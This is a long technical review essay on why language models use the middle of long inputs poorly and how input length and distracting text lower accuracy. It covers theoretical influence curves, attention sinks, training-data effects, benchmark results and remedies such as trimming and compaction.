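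$$N = (1-\alpha)\,I + \alpha M, \qquad M_{ij} = \frac{1}{i} \text{ for } j \leq i$$

$I$ leaves every token as it was, and $M$ averages each token with all earlier ones. After $H$ layers, the last row of $N^H$ gives each token's influence on the final token, which the model uses to predict the next word.

A case with four tokens, two layers and $\alpha = 0.5$ illustrates how this works. It is far too small to represent a real model. Squaring $N$ gives $\tfrac14 I + \tfrac12 M + \tfrac14 M^2$, which corresponds to three kinds of route:

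- A quarter of the signal takes the residual path in both layers. All of it comes from token 4.
- Half of it takes the residual path in one layer and goes through attention in the other. It comes equally from all four tokens, 0.25 each.
- The last quarter goes through attention twice, so it is an average of averages. Token 1 is in all four of the first-layer averages, with shares of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so its weight is a quarter of their sum, 0.521. Token 2 gets 0.271, token 3 gets 0.146, and token 4, which appears only in its own average, gets 0.063.

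| Route | Share of signal | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual path twice | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention once | 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Attention twice | 1/4 | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| **Total influence** | | **0.26** | **0.19** | **0.16** | **0.39** |

For token 1, the total is ½ × 0.250 + ¼ × 0.521 = 0.255. For token 4, it is ¼ × 1 + ½ × 0.250 + ¼ × 0.063 = 0.391. Repeated averaging raises the first token's total and the residual path raises the last token's, while the tokens in between get little from either.

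For long inputs, Chowdhury replaces the matrix with a smooth curve. If $x$ runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, a signal that goes through attention in every layer has the density

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

This density rises without limit towards the start of the input. Chowdhury calls the middle a "factorial dead zone", because $(H-1)!$ is about $2.6 \times 10^{22}$ for a 24-layer model. The term overstates the middle's weakness, because residual connections let signals skip some attention layers and reach the middle much more easily. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and 24 layers, the density halfway through the input is about $10^{-26}$ for attention alone, but about $10^{-4}$ in Chowdhury's full formula, which includes residual connections. An even spread would give 1.

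Chowdhury then measured influence in Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model with 24 layers, before any training. For an input of 2,048 tokens, the curve was U-shaped, and the ranking of positions by influence matched the formula's almost exactly, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Removing rotary encoding made almost no difference, because vectors that point in random directions still do so after being rotated. Two untrained GPT-2 models also had U-shaped curves.

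The U-shape remained after pretraining. Averaged over 200 texts, the highest influence was about 100 times the lowest before training and about 1,000 times the lowest afterwards. Unlike the untrained model, the trained model also had sharp spikes of influence at the boundaries between documents. When Chowdhury trained a fresh copy for 100 steps, such spikes appeared within about 50 steps, and influence in the middle fell relative to the end.

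Chowdhury concludes that standard training does not overcome the built-in valley. He suggests that the signal that would teach the model to use the middle has to travel back along the same weak routes, so the model learns more slowly there. But the valley becomes ten times deeper during training, which one would also expect if the data rewards attention to the ends. The measurements show that the U-shape exists at the start of training, but not that the architecture maintains it.

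### When influence collapses onto the first token

If attention contributes a fixed share in each layer, the U-shape in this model eventually disappears as layers are added. In the four-token example, the dip is gone after five layers, and after ten the first token has 87% of the influence. If attention's share is lowered to 10% per layer, the U-shape is still there after ten layers.

| Layers | Attention's share per layer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
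|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.46 |

What matters is the total amount of attention across the layers. Two layers at 50% and ten at 10% both add up to 1, and their curves are similar. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a general version of this. They let attention's share $\lambda_t$ differ from layer to layer and, provided the weights stay within bounds, found two possible outcomes as depth grows without limit:

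$$\sum_t \lambda_t = \infty \;\Rightarrow\; \text{all influence goes to the first token}, \qquad \sum_t \lambda_t < \infty \;\Rightarrow\; \text{later tokens keep some}$$

A real network has a limited number of layers, so its total is always finite and the theorem does not determine the shape of its curve. Herasimchyk and colleagues identify three competing forces that affect the curve. The causal mask moves influence towards the start with every layer, while stronger residual connections and positional encodings that favour nearby tokens move it towards the end.

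To see whether these forces account for real models, the researchers measured attention's share in each layer of ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion weights. Their measure compares the size of the vectors before the attention update, the update itself, and the result:

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lVert X_t \rVert + \lVert \text{Attn}_t \rVert - \lVert X_{t-1} \rVert}{2\,\lVert X_t \rVert}$$

For example, if attention adds an update of length 2 at right angles to a vector of length 10, the result has length 10.2 and attention's share is about 11%. The researchers used these shares to predict an influence curve, then compared it with how strongly the model's prediction responded to small changes at each position.

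The score is the average distance that influence would have to move to turn the predicted curve into the measured one, as a fraction of the input's length. Across 30 combinations of models and 256-token texts, the average score was 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 for a fixed half-and-half mixture, and 0.09 for the measured shares. At 2,048 tokens, the measured shares still gave the best predictions for all ten models, though only narrowly for BLOOM-7B, where they scored 0.14 and the half-and-half mixture scored 0.15. Erasing tokens one at a time, instead of making small changes to them, gave similar results.

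The researchers also weakened or strengthened attention in six trained models by multiplying its output in every layer by 0.8 or 1.2. The theory correctly predicted the direction of all 24 changes in influence at the start and end, although four were too small to distinguish from zero. It was much worse at predicting their size. For BLOOM-7B at 0.8, it predicted that the last 26 tokens' share of influence would rise by 8.4 percentage points, but the share rose by 2.3. The researchers suggest that later layers partly compensate for the change.

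This is good evidence that the theory describes how influence flows through trained models, but weaker evidence that the pattern is built in, because the shares come from trained models. Chowdhury made the same objection to an earlier version of the work. For models with ALiBi, the researchers removed all content from the attention scores but still used the trained shares. For models with rotary encoding, they also used the trained models' attention.

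The U-shape is not mathematically necessary. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token example that obeys the causal mask and their other basic assumptions but gives the middle token 84% of the influence. Huan and Yuan (2026) likewise conclude in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* that neither the causal mask nor residual connections alone force a U-shape. Training can change a network's attention shares, so the network can in principle favour any position.

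### Attention sinks

In many trained models, attention heads (the parallel attention operations within a layer) give most of their attention to the first token, even when it carries no meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Sinks are an obvious possible explanation for why models use information at the start of the context better than information in the middle.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes attention sinks to the causal mask. Every later token can attend to the first one, but the first token never receives information from any other, so it is a stable place to put attention that a head does not use elsewhere. The head has to put that attention somewhere because its shares must add up to one. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks are useful because attention to a nearly empty token slows the mixing of information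 between the other tokens, which makes the model less sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Wu and colleagues' theory fits the location of sinks well. It predicts that if the mask lets every token attend to a group of opening tokens, the group will share the influence, and earlier experiments had found sinks on all of those tokens.

But a sink is usually a single token, while the document experiments involve whole passages. A model can give most of its attention to a first token with no content and still not use the first passage. Sinks alone also don't seem to explain the dip. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer contexts, but the dip in accuracy is generally smaller in larger models.

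### The case for learning

*Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs* (Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, 2025) makes the main case that training produces the dip. The researchers borrowed two memory tests from psychology, in which people also tend to remember the start and end of a list best. In free recall, the model sees a list of 64 random nouns and must repeat them all in any order. In running span, it must repeat only the last one to seven. The researchers trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model from scratch on 100,000 lists.

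After training on free recall alone, all three models recalled the whole list almost perfectly, usually starting with the first items. After training on running span, they best recalled the items closest to the end. When the researchers trained them on both tasks together, the GPT-2 models' recall of the full list became U-shaped. The Llama model still recalled nearly everything, but began its answers from both ends of the list. A third task, filling in the missing part of a sequence of symbols, gave similar results.

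These experiments show that the built-in U-shape does not have to lead to a dip in accuracy. All the GPT-2 models had the same causal mask and residual connections, but whether their accuracy dipped depended on their training task. However, recall after free-recall training was so close to perfect that a small weakness in the middle might not have shown, and the inputs were very short, at 64 words.

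The tasks alone cannot explain the U-shape either. Running span rewards recall of the end and free recall rewards every position equally, so the combined training does not favour the start over the middle. Salvatore and colleagues attribute the start's advantage to these models processing text in order. A recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time, also favoured the start when trained on free recall, but T5, whose encoder processes the list in both directions, did not. The two networks differ in many other ways, so the comparison only suggests that one-way processing is the cause.

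The same study provides the most direct test of attention sinks. When the researchers disrupted the layers with the strongest sinks, the advantage of the start disappeared, and the GPT-2 models lost their U-shape. Performance on running span did not change significantly. These layers therefore matter for recalling the start, but the intervention also disrupted everything else they do, and free recall became worse across the whole list.

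Wu and colleagues had found that data plays a similar role. They trained small attention-only networks on sequences of eight labelled items to give the label that matched a final item. When the right answer was equally likely to be anywhere, the networks were biased towards the start, and more strongly with more layers, but they showed no U-shape. A U-shape appeared only when the training answers were always in either the first or the last position and the network had a positional encoding. Training with answers only at the start, only in the middle or only at the end did not produce one. In Chowdhury's theory, residual connections give the last token its advantage. These networks had no residual connections, so the lack of a U-shape after training on evenly spread answers is not evidence against that theory.

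Ordinary training text plausibly rewards attention to both ends. News articles put the main facts first, and the next word in any text depends heavily on the words just before it. But Wu and colleagues note that nobody knows where useful information tends to appear in natural language, so applying findings from word lists to commercial models remains a guess.

### Changing where the answers are in training

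The clearest way to test whether the weakness is built in or learned is to keep the architecture the same and change where the useful information appears in the training data. Yu, Han and Park (2026) did this for dense retrievers in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* These search models turn each document into a single vector and rank documents by how closely their vectors match the query's. They do not write answers, but they often select the documents that a chatbot receives.

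The researchers split Wikipedia articles into thirds and had GPT-4o-mini write questions answerable from only one third. Three other models checked each question, and the researchers kept it only if all three agreed on the right third by a clear margin. They then fine-tuned four versions of each of eight small models, one on questions about the start, one on the middle, one on the end, and one on all three equally. Each training set had about 41,000 examples and the same mix of document lengths.

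In all eight models, the retrievers worked best on the part of the document their training had emphasised. The table shows how sensitive five of the models were to position on short passages. A value of 0.592 means the ranking score was 59.2% lower at the worst position than at the best.

| Model | Causal mask | Trained on start | Trained on middle | Trained on end | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
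| BERT-base | No | 0.281 | 0.371 | 0.533 | 0.136 |
| ModernBERT-large | No | 0.348 | 0.166 | 0.335 | 0.082 |
| GPT-2-medium | Yes | 0.592 | 0.233 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
| BLOOM-560M | Yes | 0.536 | 0.290 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
| TinyLlama, no positional encoding | Yes | 0.561 | 0.271 | 0.389 | 0.132 |

The models with a causal mask matter most here because their document vector is the final vector of the last token, which is what the architectural theories analyse. These models favoured the end before fine-tuning, but a modest amount of training made them favour the start or the middle instead. Even the TinyLlama model without positional encoding learned to favour the end, which Wu and colleagues' small networks could not do with a causal mask alone.

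Yu and colleagues report that balanced training reduced sensitivity to position by 56–87%. The reduction depends partly on which skewed version the balanced one is compared with. For GPT-2-medium, it is 86% compared with the version trained on the start, but 66% compared with the one trained on the middle. All of these skewed versions are artificial, so the figures do not measure how much balanced data would improve a retriever with ordinary training. Balanced training left some sensitivity in every model, and the researchers found traces of the original tendencies in some models' internal vectors. Still, the balanced versions' average ranking scores were about as good as those of the best skewed ones.

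Developers can train chat models on the same principle. *Layer-Specific Scaling of Positional Encodings for Superior Long-Context Modeling* (2025) describes fine-tuning on examples that put the key information in the middle, but notes that the data takes considerable human effort to prepare and the training requires a lot of computation.

### Changing attention and positional encodings

Other remedies adjust a model after training. A 2024 method by Hsieh and colleagues estimates how much attention each position gets regardless of content and subtracts that amount. Chowdhury credits it with significantly improving the use of the middle of the context. Other methods rescale the rotary encoding so that distant tokens lose less attention. Most apply the same change to every prompt, but *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) proposes choosing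 the change for each question.

If such a method improves accuracy in the middle, it shows that uneven attention contributes to the errors. It does not show whether the unevenness was built in or learned, since subtracting either kind of bias would help equally. Chowdhury argues that changes to positional encodings "merely treat the symptom", because the U-shape appears even without positional encodings. That holds for untrained models, but Herasimchyk and colleagues show that positional encodings can shift influence towards the end in trained ones, so changing them may do more than Chowdhury allows. Making influence more even may still not be enough, since Huan and Yuan found in small simulations that balancing sensitivity across positions did not always reduce the deficit in the middle.

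The prompt can also create a position bias. In multiple-choice tests without step-by-step reasoning, Li and colleagues compared results with and without five worked examples in the prompt. Adding the examples increased the gap between the best and worst answer positions from 15.3 to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B and from 1.6 to 10.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. For GPT-5.2, the gap fell slightly, from 3.6 to 2.2. The architecture and weights stayed the same, so this part of the bias came from the prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, without examples, reduced the gap from 12.1 to 2.7 for Qwen3-235B but did not change it for GPT-5.2.

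Users can also repeat the task at the end of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that this worked at 8,000 tokens but was less reliable at 64,000. Four older models had lost accuracy at 64,000 tokens when the task was in the middle. With the task repeated, two recovered fully, but the other two stayed 10 and 12 points below their scores when the task appeared only at the end.

### Does influence before training predict accuracy?

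The architectural account can explain the errors in the document experiments only if the positions with little influence in an untrained model are also the ones where the trained model gives wrong answers. Chowdhury says that the measure of influence does not directly measure accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection to future work.

The available results suggest that the weakness in the middle is only loosely linked to architecture. Nearly all the models in the document experiments have a causal mask and residual connections, yet only some had a deep dip in performance in the middle. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes that some models favour the start and others the end, and that the pattern changes with the task and input length. The models that Li and colleagues tested had a shallow U-shaped performance curve on documents, but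 on multiple-choice questions they generally did best when the right answer came first. A fixed architectural tendency cannot explain these differences by itself.

The effects also differ in size. Influence varied by a factor of about 1,000 across positions in the trained Qwen2-0.5B, while accuracy in the 20-document test varied by only 6.8 points in English for Qwen3-1.7B, a somewhat larger model from the same family. One reason may be that the influence curves average over whole texts, in which most tokens have little to do with the next word. To answer a question, a model only has to pick out one relevant passage, and a trained model can give that passage a lot of attention even if its position usually gets very little.

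Present evidence suggests that the architecture favours the start and end of the context even before training, and that training largely determines whether this leads to lower accuracy in the middle. Chowdhury's untrained models support the first claim. The evidence for the second comes from the GPT-2 models that recalled whole lists almost perfectly and the retrievers that learned to favour the middle. All of these are small models with short inputs, so the relative influence of architecture and training could be different in a frontier model with a million tokens in its context.

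To settle the question, researchers would have to vary the architecture and the training data in the same experiment. They could build several transformers whose influence curves differ before training, for example by changing the strength of the residual connections. They would then train copies of each on long documents, with the answers at the start, in the middle, at the end or evenly spread, and measure accuracy at every position throughout training. If the models whose influence curves had a deeper valley before training still had a deeper dip in accuracy after training on evenly spread answers, the architecture would have caused that difference. If their accuracy curves converged, the architecture would affect only how quickly a model learns to use the middle.

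## Does length itself do the harm, or what fills the input?

A model that used every position equally well could still become less reliable as its input grew. This decline is called context rot, after Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), which tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. Chroma concludes that longer input lowers reliability even when the task stays equally simple. The company makes a database for finding relevant text to give to a model, so it benefits when models need such help, as The Decoder's *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse* pointed out.

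The other interpretation is that longer inputs do harm mainly because they contain more text that the model can mistake for the answer. If so, adding a long irrelevant appendix to a prompt is nearly harmless, while adding an outdated draft of the same length is dangerous. Both would be equally bad if length itself did the harm.

### What Chroma tested

Most of Chroma's experiments were variations on the needle-in-a-haystack test, with eight input lengths and eleven needle positions. The surrounding text was either essays by the programmer Paul Graham or research papers. For each type of text, Chroma wrote one question and eight alternative needles that answered it, and measured how close each needle was in meaning to the question.

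On short inputs, the models did well even with the needles least similar to the question. As the input grew, every model's accuracy fell, and it fell faster when the needle and question were less similar. The needle's position made no notable difference. Chroma attributes the decline to length because the question and needle stayed the same while the irrelevant text grew. But Chroma wrote the needles to blend in with a main topic of the surrounding text, so a longer input probably also contained more passages that resembled the needle.

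A second experiment added distractors. The question asked for the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate, and the correct answer, contained in the needle, was to write every week. One distractor was different advice from a college professor, and another was advice the author no longer believed in, from the same classmate. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss grew as the input got longer.

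The models also failed in different ways. Claude models hallucinated least, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to say they could find no answer. GPT models hallucinated most, often giving a confident wrong answer when distractors were present.

Chroma also varied the surrounding text without changing its length. Shuffling its sentences improved the average performance of all 18 models, although one might expect a needle to stand out more in a coherent essay. Chroma has no explanation for this. Among the essays, the models found needles about research papers more easily than needles about writing, but among the research papers the needle's topic made little difference. Length is therefore not the only thing that affects performance.

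The most realistic experiment used 306 questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant. The full histories averaged about 113,000 tokens, and trimmed versions with only the relevant parts averaged about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the trimmed version. Letting the models reason first improved scores on both versions but did not close the gap.

Claude models had the widest gap, largely because they abstained. When asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 abstained, falsely stating that the history did not give the dates. The experiment imitates how people use chatbots well, but the trimming shortened the input and also removed distractors and the need to search, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these three changes.

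In the last experiment, the models had to copy a sequence of 25 to 10,000 words in which one word differed from the rest, such as a single "apples" among repetitions of "apple". Every model copied less accurately as the sequence grew.

- Claude Opus 4 declined most slowly, but refused 2.89% of the tasks, sometimes because it said the text might be under copyright.
- GPT-4.1 refused 2.55%.
- Gemini models began to produce words that were not in the input at around 500 to 750 words.
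- Qwen3-8B produced unrelated text from about 5,000 words, including a passage about needing a break and perhaps going to the beach.

A one-line program could do this task perfectly. However, a longer sequence also requires a longer answer, and the model's output becomes part of its context, so the experiment tests more than reading.

### Tests in which the evidence is easy to find

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that length itself does harm. The researchers took short problems and put the evidence at the start of the input, the question at the end, and filler between them. The tasks were adding up three of 50 listed variables, school maths, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and short programming exercises.

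The researchers separately asked two small open models to recite the evidence, to check that they could find it. With essays as filler and 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems word for word, as many as with short inputs. Its accuracy in answering them was still 24.2 points lower than with short inputs.

The essays might have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. In one example, a model had to work out $x_3$ from $x_1 = 100$, $x_2 = x_1$ and $x_3 = x_2 + 46$. After 25,000 spaces, it correctly wrote that $x_2$ was 100, then wrote that it could not find $x_3$ because it lacked the value of $x_2$. Accuracy also fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral 7B when the researchers put the evidence and question together after the spaces, so the distance between them was not the only problem.

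The researchers then masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The filler still took up position numbers, so the model processed the same words as in the short prompt, but with a large gap in their numbering. The table gives accuracy without filler and with 30,000 tokens of it.

| Model | Filler | Adding variables | School maths | MMLU | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Masked | 97.0 → 47.0 | 86.1 → 66.5 | 62.8 → 41.7 | 57.3 → 7.3 |
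| Mistral 7B | Masked | 66.0 → 32.0 | 64.5 → 49.4 | 53.8 → 42.0 | 34.8 → 26.9 |
| GPT-4o | Blanks | 100 → 100 | 87.8 → 80.8 | 82.4 → 81.4 | 68.3 → 65.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 | Blanks | 100 → 100 | 83.2 → 89.4 | 81.9 → 78.0 | 86.0 → 84.2 |

Two commercial models lost much less, and one of them, Gemini, improved at maths. The results for a third, Claude, are hard to interpret. The published figures for two of its tasks are identical, which is probably a copying error. Its accuracy on MMLU fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Random guessing among four options would give about 25%, so Claude must often have failed to choose any option.

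### Are blanks and masks a fair test?

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) argues that masking does not measure the effect of length, because models are never trained on inputs with the gaps that masking leaves. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in various kinds of filler and asked five small open models for the code. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The last column shows how much less probable the right code typically became at 32,000 tokens than in a prompt without filler. It covers masked number filler, visible number filler and rival statements.

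| Text around the evidence | Accuracy | Probability of the right code |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text, 32,000 tokens | 96–99% | Almost unchanged |
| The same text, masked | 48–54% | Divided by 3.3 |
| Statements of other codes, 8,000–32,000 tokens | 11–21% | Divided by 117 |

So the neutral text did a lot of harm, but only when the model could not attend to it. This is a serious objection to masking as a test of length. Blanks may be a poor test too. At 4,096 tokens, the same model answered 59.1% of MMLU questions correctly without filler, 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with that text masked and only 36.0% with blanks. But in the experiments by Du and colleagues, blanks generally did less harm than essays.

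The evidence for competition is weaker than the table suggests. The subjects of the rival statements were drawn at random from 51 nouns, so some statements gave a different code for the river. Inputs of 32,000 tokens contained about 50 such contradictions on average, and nothing in the prompt indicated which code was right, so no reader could answer reliably. In shorter inputs without a contradiction, the five models were right 97–100% of the time, even though the statements had the same form as the evidence. The study shows that contradictions greatly reduce accuracy, but Liu did not measure the effect of statements that merely resemble the evidence in inputs longer than about 2,000 tokens.

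It also does not refute the claim that length harms reasoning. Liu's test with neutral text was a simple lookup, apart from the MMLU questions at up to 4,096 tokens. Du and colleagues found their 24.2-point loss with visible essays at 30,000 tokens, so the objection to masking does not apply. Llama may have paid more attention to the essays when solving the problem than when reciting it, so distraction could still explain part of the loss.

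### Changing the distractors at a fixed length

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, avoided contradictions by using "hard distractors", Wikipedia passages that were relevant to a question but did not contain its answer. They kept the input length fixed and varied the share of hard distractors, filling the rest with either random passages or repeated text beginning "The grass is green." At 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell steeply as the share of hard distractors rose from 0% to 10%, then much more slowly. In one case, with Qwen2.5-7B, the increase from 0% to 10% caused 58% of the total loss in accuracy.

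This is better evidence that resemblance alone can do harm. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in inputs of about 1,500 tokens. The small model Phi-2 gave exactly the right answer to 52.5% of questions when it had only the relevant passage, and 24.5% when it also had 19 hard distractors. Replacing 15 of the 19 with less relevant passages raised accuracy only to 30.5%. The four remaining distractors may have caused most of the loss, which would fit the steep initial fall, or simply having 19 other passages may have caused it. A second model, given longer excerpts, gained nothing on this measure from the replacement.

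Gao and colleagues also found an effect that seems to depend more on length than on content. They started with two versions of a 131,000-token input, one with 80% hard distractors and the other with 80% random passages, and shortened each by removing only that material. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both until about 47,000 tokens remained. Removing hard distractors helped more only below that length, as their share of the input approached zero.

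In the second version, the number of hard distractors stayed the same, yet removing random passages still raised accuracy. So unrelated text lowered accuracy at such lengths for these two models, which have 7 and 8 billion weights. This does not directly contradict Liu's lookup results, because the text was up to four times as long and the questions were harder.

### Possible mechanisms

The leading explanation for the harm from distractors is that they take attention from the passage with the answer, since attention shares add up to one. If a share $p$ of the surrounding text is hard distractors and the rest is easy filler, the attention left for the answer passage is roughly

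$$\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)\,a + p\,b}, \qquad a = \frac{T_d}{T_g}\,e^{-\Delta_e}, \quad b = \frac{T_d}{T_g}\,e^{-\Delta_h}$$

Here $T_d$ and $T_g$ are the numbers of tokens in the surrounding text and the answer passage. The margins $\Delta_e$ and $\Delta_h$ are how far the attention scores of easy filler and hard distractors fall below those of the answer passage. (The formula in *The First Drop of Ink* omits $T_g$, which changes the values of $a$ and $b$ but not their ratio, and includes a small term for the question and instructions.)

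Gao and colleagues measured the margins in the few attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B that retrieve information. The margins were about 7–10 for easy filler and 2–3 for hard distractors, with an average difference of 5.83. A token in a hard distractor therefore receives about $e^{5.83}$, or 340, times as much attention as a token of easy filler.

Suppose a 125-token answer passage sits in 128,000 tokens of other text, and its attention scores exceed those of easy filler by 8.5 and those of hard distractors by 2.67. If the other text is all easy filler, the answer passage gets 83% of the attention in these heads. Its share falls to 12% when hard distractors make up 10% of the other text, and to 1.4% when they make up all of it. Most of the loss therefore comes from the first tenth of hard distractors, as it did in the experiments.

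Liu's measurements partly support this account. Across 126,473 trials, attention to the evidence explained 35–58% of the variation in the right answer's probability, depending on the model, while length explained 2–8%. But when the input contained no contradictions, attention explained only 2–10%. Liu also did not test whether changing the attention changes the answers. Gao and colleagues tried this by sharpening softmax, which should have increased the answer passage's share of attention, but accuracy fell. They suggest that the change disrupted a model trained without it.

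The formula also does not easily explain the shortening experiments. If random passages take little attention, removing them should help far less than removing hard distractors, yet the gains were nearly equal for most of the shortening. Random Wikipedia passages may compete for attention more than a repeated sentence about grass does, but something other than lost attention is probably involved.

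Models may also do worse on long inputs because they were trained on too few of them. Du and colleagues link the losses in their masked tests to earlier work on an uneven distribution of positions in training. The difference between masked and visible text in Liu's lookups also suggests that unfamiliar gaps in position do harm. Training on longer texts helped Hunyuan-A13B find information in the middle of its input, as described earlier. None of these findings directly tests whether training on more long examples would prevent the losses on reasoning tasks.

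A model may also find the evidence but fail to use it when it is far from the question. That would explain why Llama could recite problems it could not solve, but not why some losses remained when the evidence was right next to the question.

### Long-context scores in late 2026

Current models are much better at using long inputs than the ones Chroma tested. One benchmark, AA-LCR, has 100 questions that require combining information from several company reports, legal documents or similar texts. Each set of documents averages about 100,000 tokens. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the benchmark in August 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 69%, and human testers typically got 40–60% right on their first attempt. Kimi K3 leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, with 88.7%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 88.3% and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 86.3%. The comparison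 is approximate because the benchmark has been revised.

Another Artificial Analysis test consists of questions about long, fragmented medical records. GPT-6.2 Sol scores 98.9% for accuracy, which the company measures separately from completeness.

Scores are lower and vary more when an input of up to a million tokens contains several near-identical passages. In the eight-needle version of the MRCR v2 test, the same request appears eight times in a long conversation, and the model must reproduce the reply to a specific instance of it. The table combines figures from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) and a comparison by CodingFleet.

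| Model | Input length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 512,000 to 1 million | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 512,000 to 1 million | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5% |

LLM Stats' *MRCR 1M* lists a score of 83.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max on a variant with about a million tokens, but the leaderboard covers only three models. The models in the table are no longer their developers' newest, although newer models are not always better at this, as Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much as Opus 4.6.

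CodingFleet reports single-needle scores of 96% for GPT-5.5 and 99% for Gemini 3 at a million tokens. Scores are much lower on the eight-needle test at a similar length, so the difference must come from the task. This supports the view that competition does more harm than length, although the eight-needle test also requires the model to keep count of the requests.

These leaderboards do not show how one model's accuracy changes with length on the same questions. *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026) provides the best recent evidence that extra text still does harm. It tested GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Opus 5.5 on 180 questions about which of four responses best suited a user. Given the full chat history of about 157,000 characters, GPT-5.6-terra chose correctly 43.3% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 54.4% of the time. Both scored 15.6 percentage points higher when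 given only the relevant parts. As in LongSeal and Chroma's conversation test, length and competing text changed together, so the result does not separate their effects.

So current models are still less accurate when the input contains a lot of text they do not need, at least on hard tasks. It is much less certain whether neutral text alone still lowers accuracy.

### What shortening the input achieves

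Shortening the input helps only if it keeps the information the model needs. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, compared two ways of cutting inputs to a quarter of their length. One removed the middle regardless of its content, and the other removed only irrelevant text. The table gives accuracy for inputs of up to 32,000 tokens on BABILong, a benchmark that hides simple facts about people and objects in passages from books.

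| Model | Full input | Middle removed | Only irrelevant text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | 5.8% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 15.8% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.7% | 28.3% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1% | 30.8% | 95.0% |

Blind trimming did the most damage to the best models, since they had the most correct answers to lose. Careful trimming clearly helped the two weaker models, but the gains for the stronger two were too small to distinguish from chance. At these lengths, irrelevant text therefore did the stronger models little or no harm. Opus still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong, although Arjmandi says it is at its ceiling. Trimming could not fix those errors, so they probably had more to do with how hard the questions were than with irrelevant text.

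Even careful trimming can make a model perform worse. On MRCR v2, removing only the irrelevant turns lowered Sonnet 4.6's score by 11.2 points, although the requests and replies it needed were still there. Arjmandi could also identify the relevant text from the structure of each dataset, which a real application cannot do. In the personalisation study, keeping only the first half of the conversation lowered accuracy by 7.2 points for GPT-5.6-terra and 6.1 for Claude Opus 5.5.

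Retrieving fewer passages can keep irrelevant text out of the input. The steep initial fall that Gao and colleagues found suggests that retrieving a few passages with high precision is better than retrieving many and filtering out some of the distractors. However, a narrower search may miss the answer.

Du and colleagues asked the model to recite the relevant evidence, then gave it only that evidence and the question in a new prompt. On maths problems padded with about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. Accuracy also rose without any filler, from 70.6% to 76.2%, so not all of the gain came from shortening the input. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on a harder document test. The method needs an extra call to the model, and any error in the recitation carries over into the answer.

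Agents may work on a task for hours, so developers often replace the history with a summary, which is called compaction. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that frequent compaction reduced frontier models' accuracy little or not at all across a broad range of long tasks, while keeping long contexts could cost up to seven times as much. Long inputs also slow the output and take more memory.

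The agent loses any detail that the summary leaves out. In *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), the summarising model is told that the agent will see only its summary. The instructions require it to keep file paths and error messages exactly, list what remains undone, and add nothing that is not in the history. A false statement in the summary would be especially harmful because the agent could no longer check it against the original.

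Another approach divides the work among separate contexts. The agent in *MEMENTO* (2026) answers questions about a book by searching it, with a window of only about 16,000 tokens. When the window fills, the agent starts again with just the question and its own notes, each 40 to 250 words long. This discards distractors, but it can also discard a passage that seemed unimportant and later turns out to matter, and the agent then has to search for it again.

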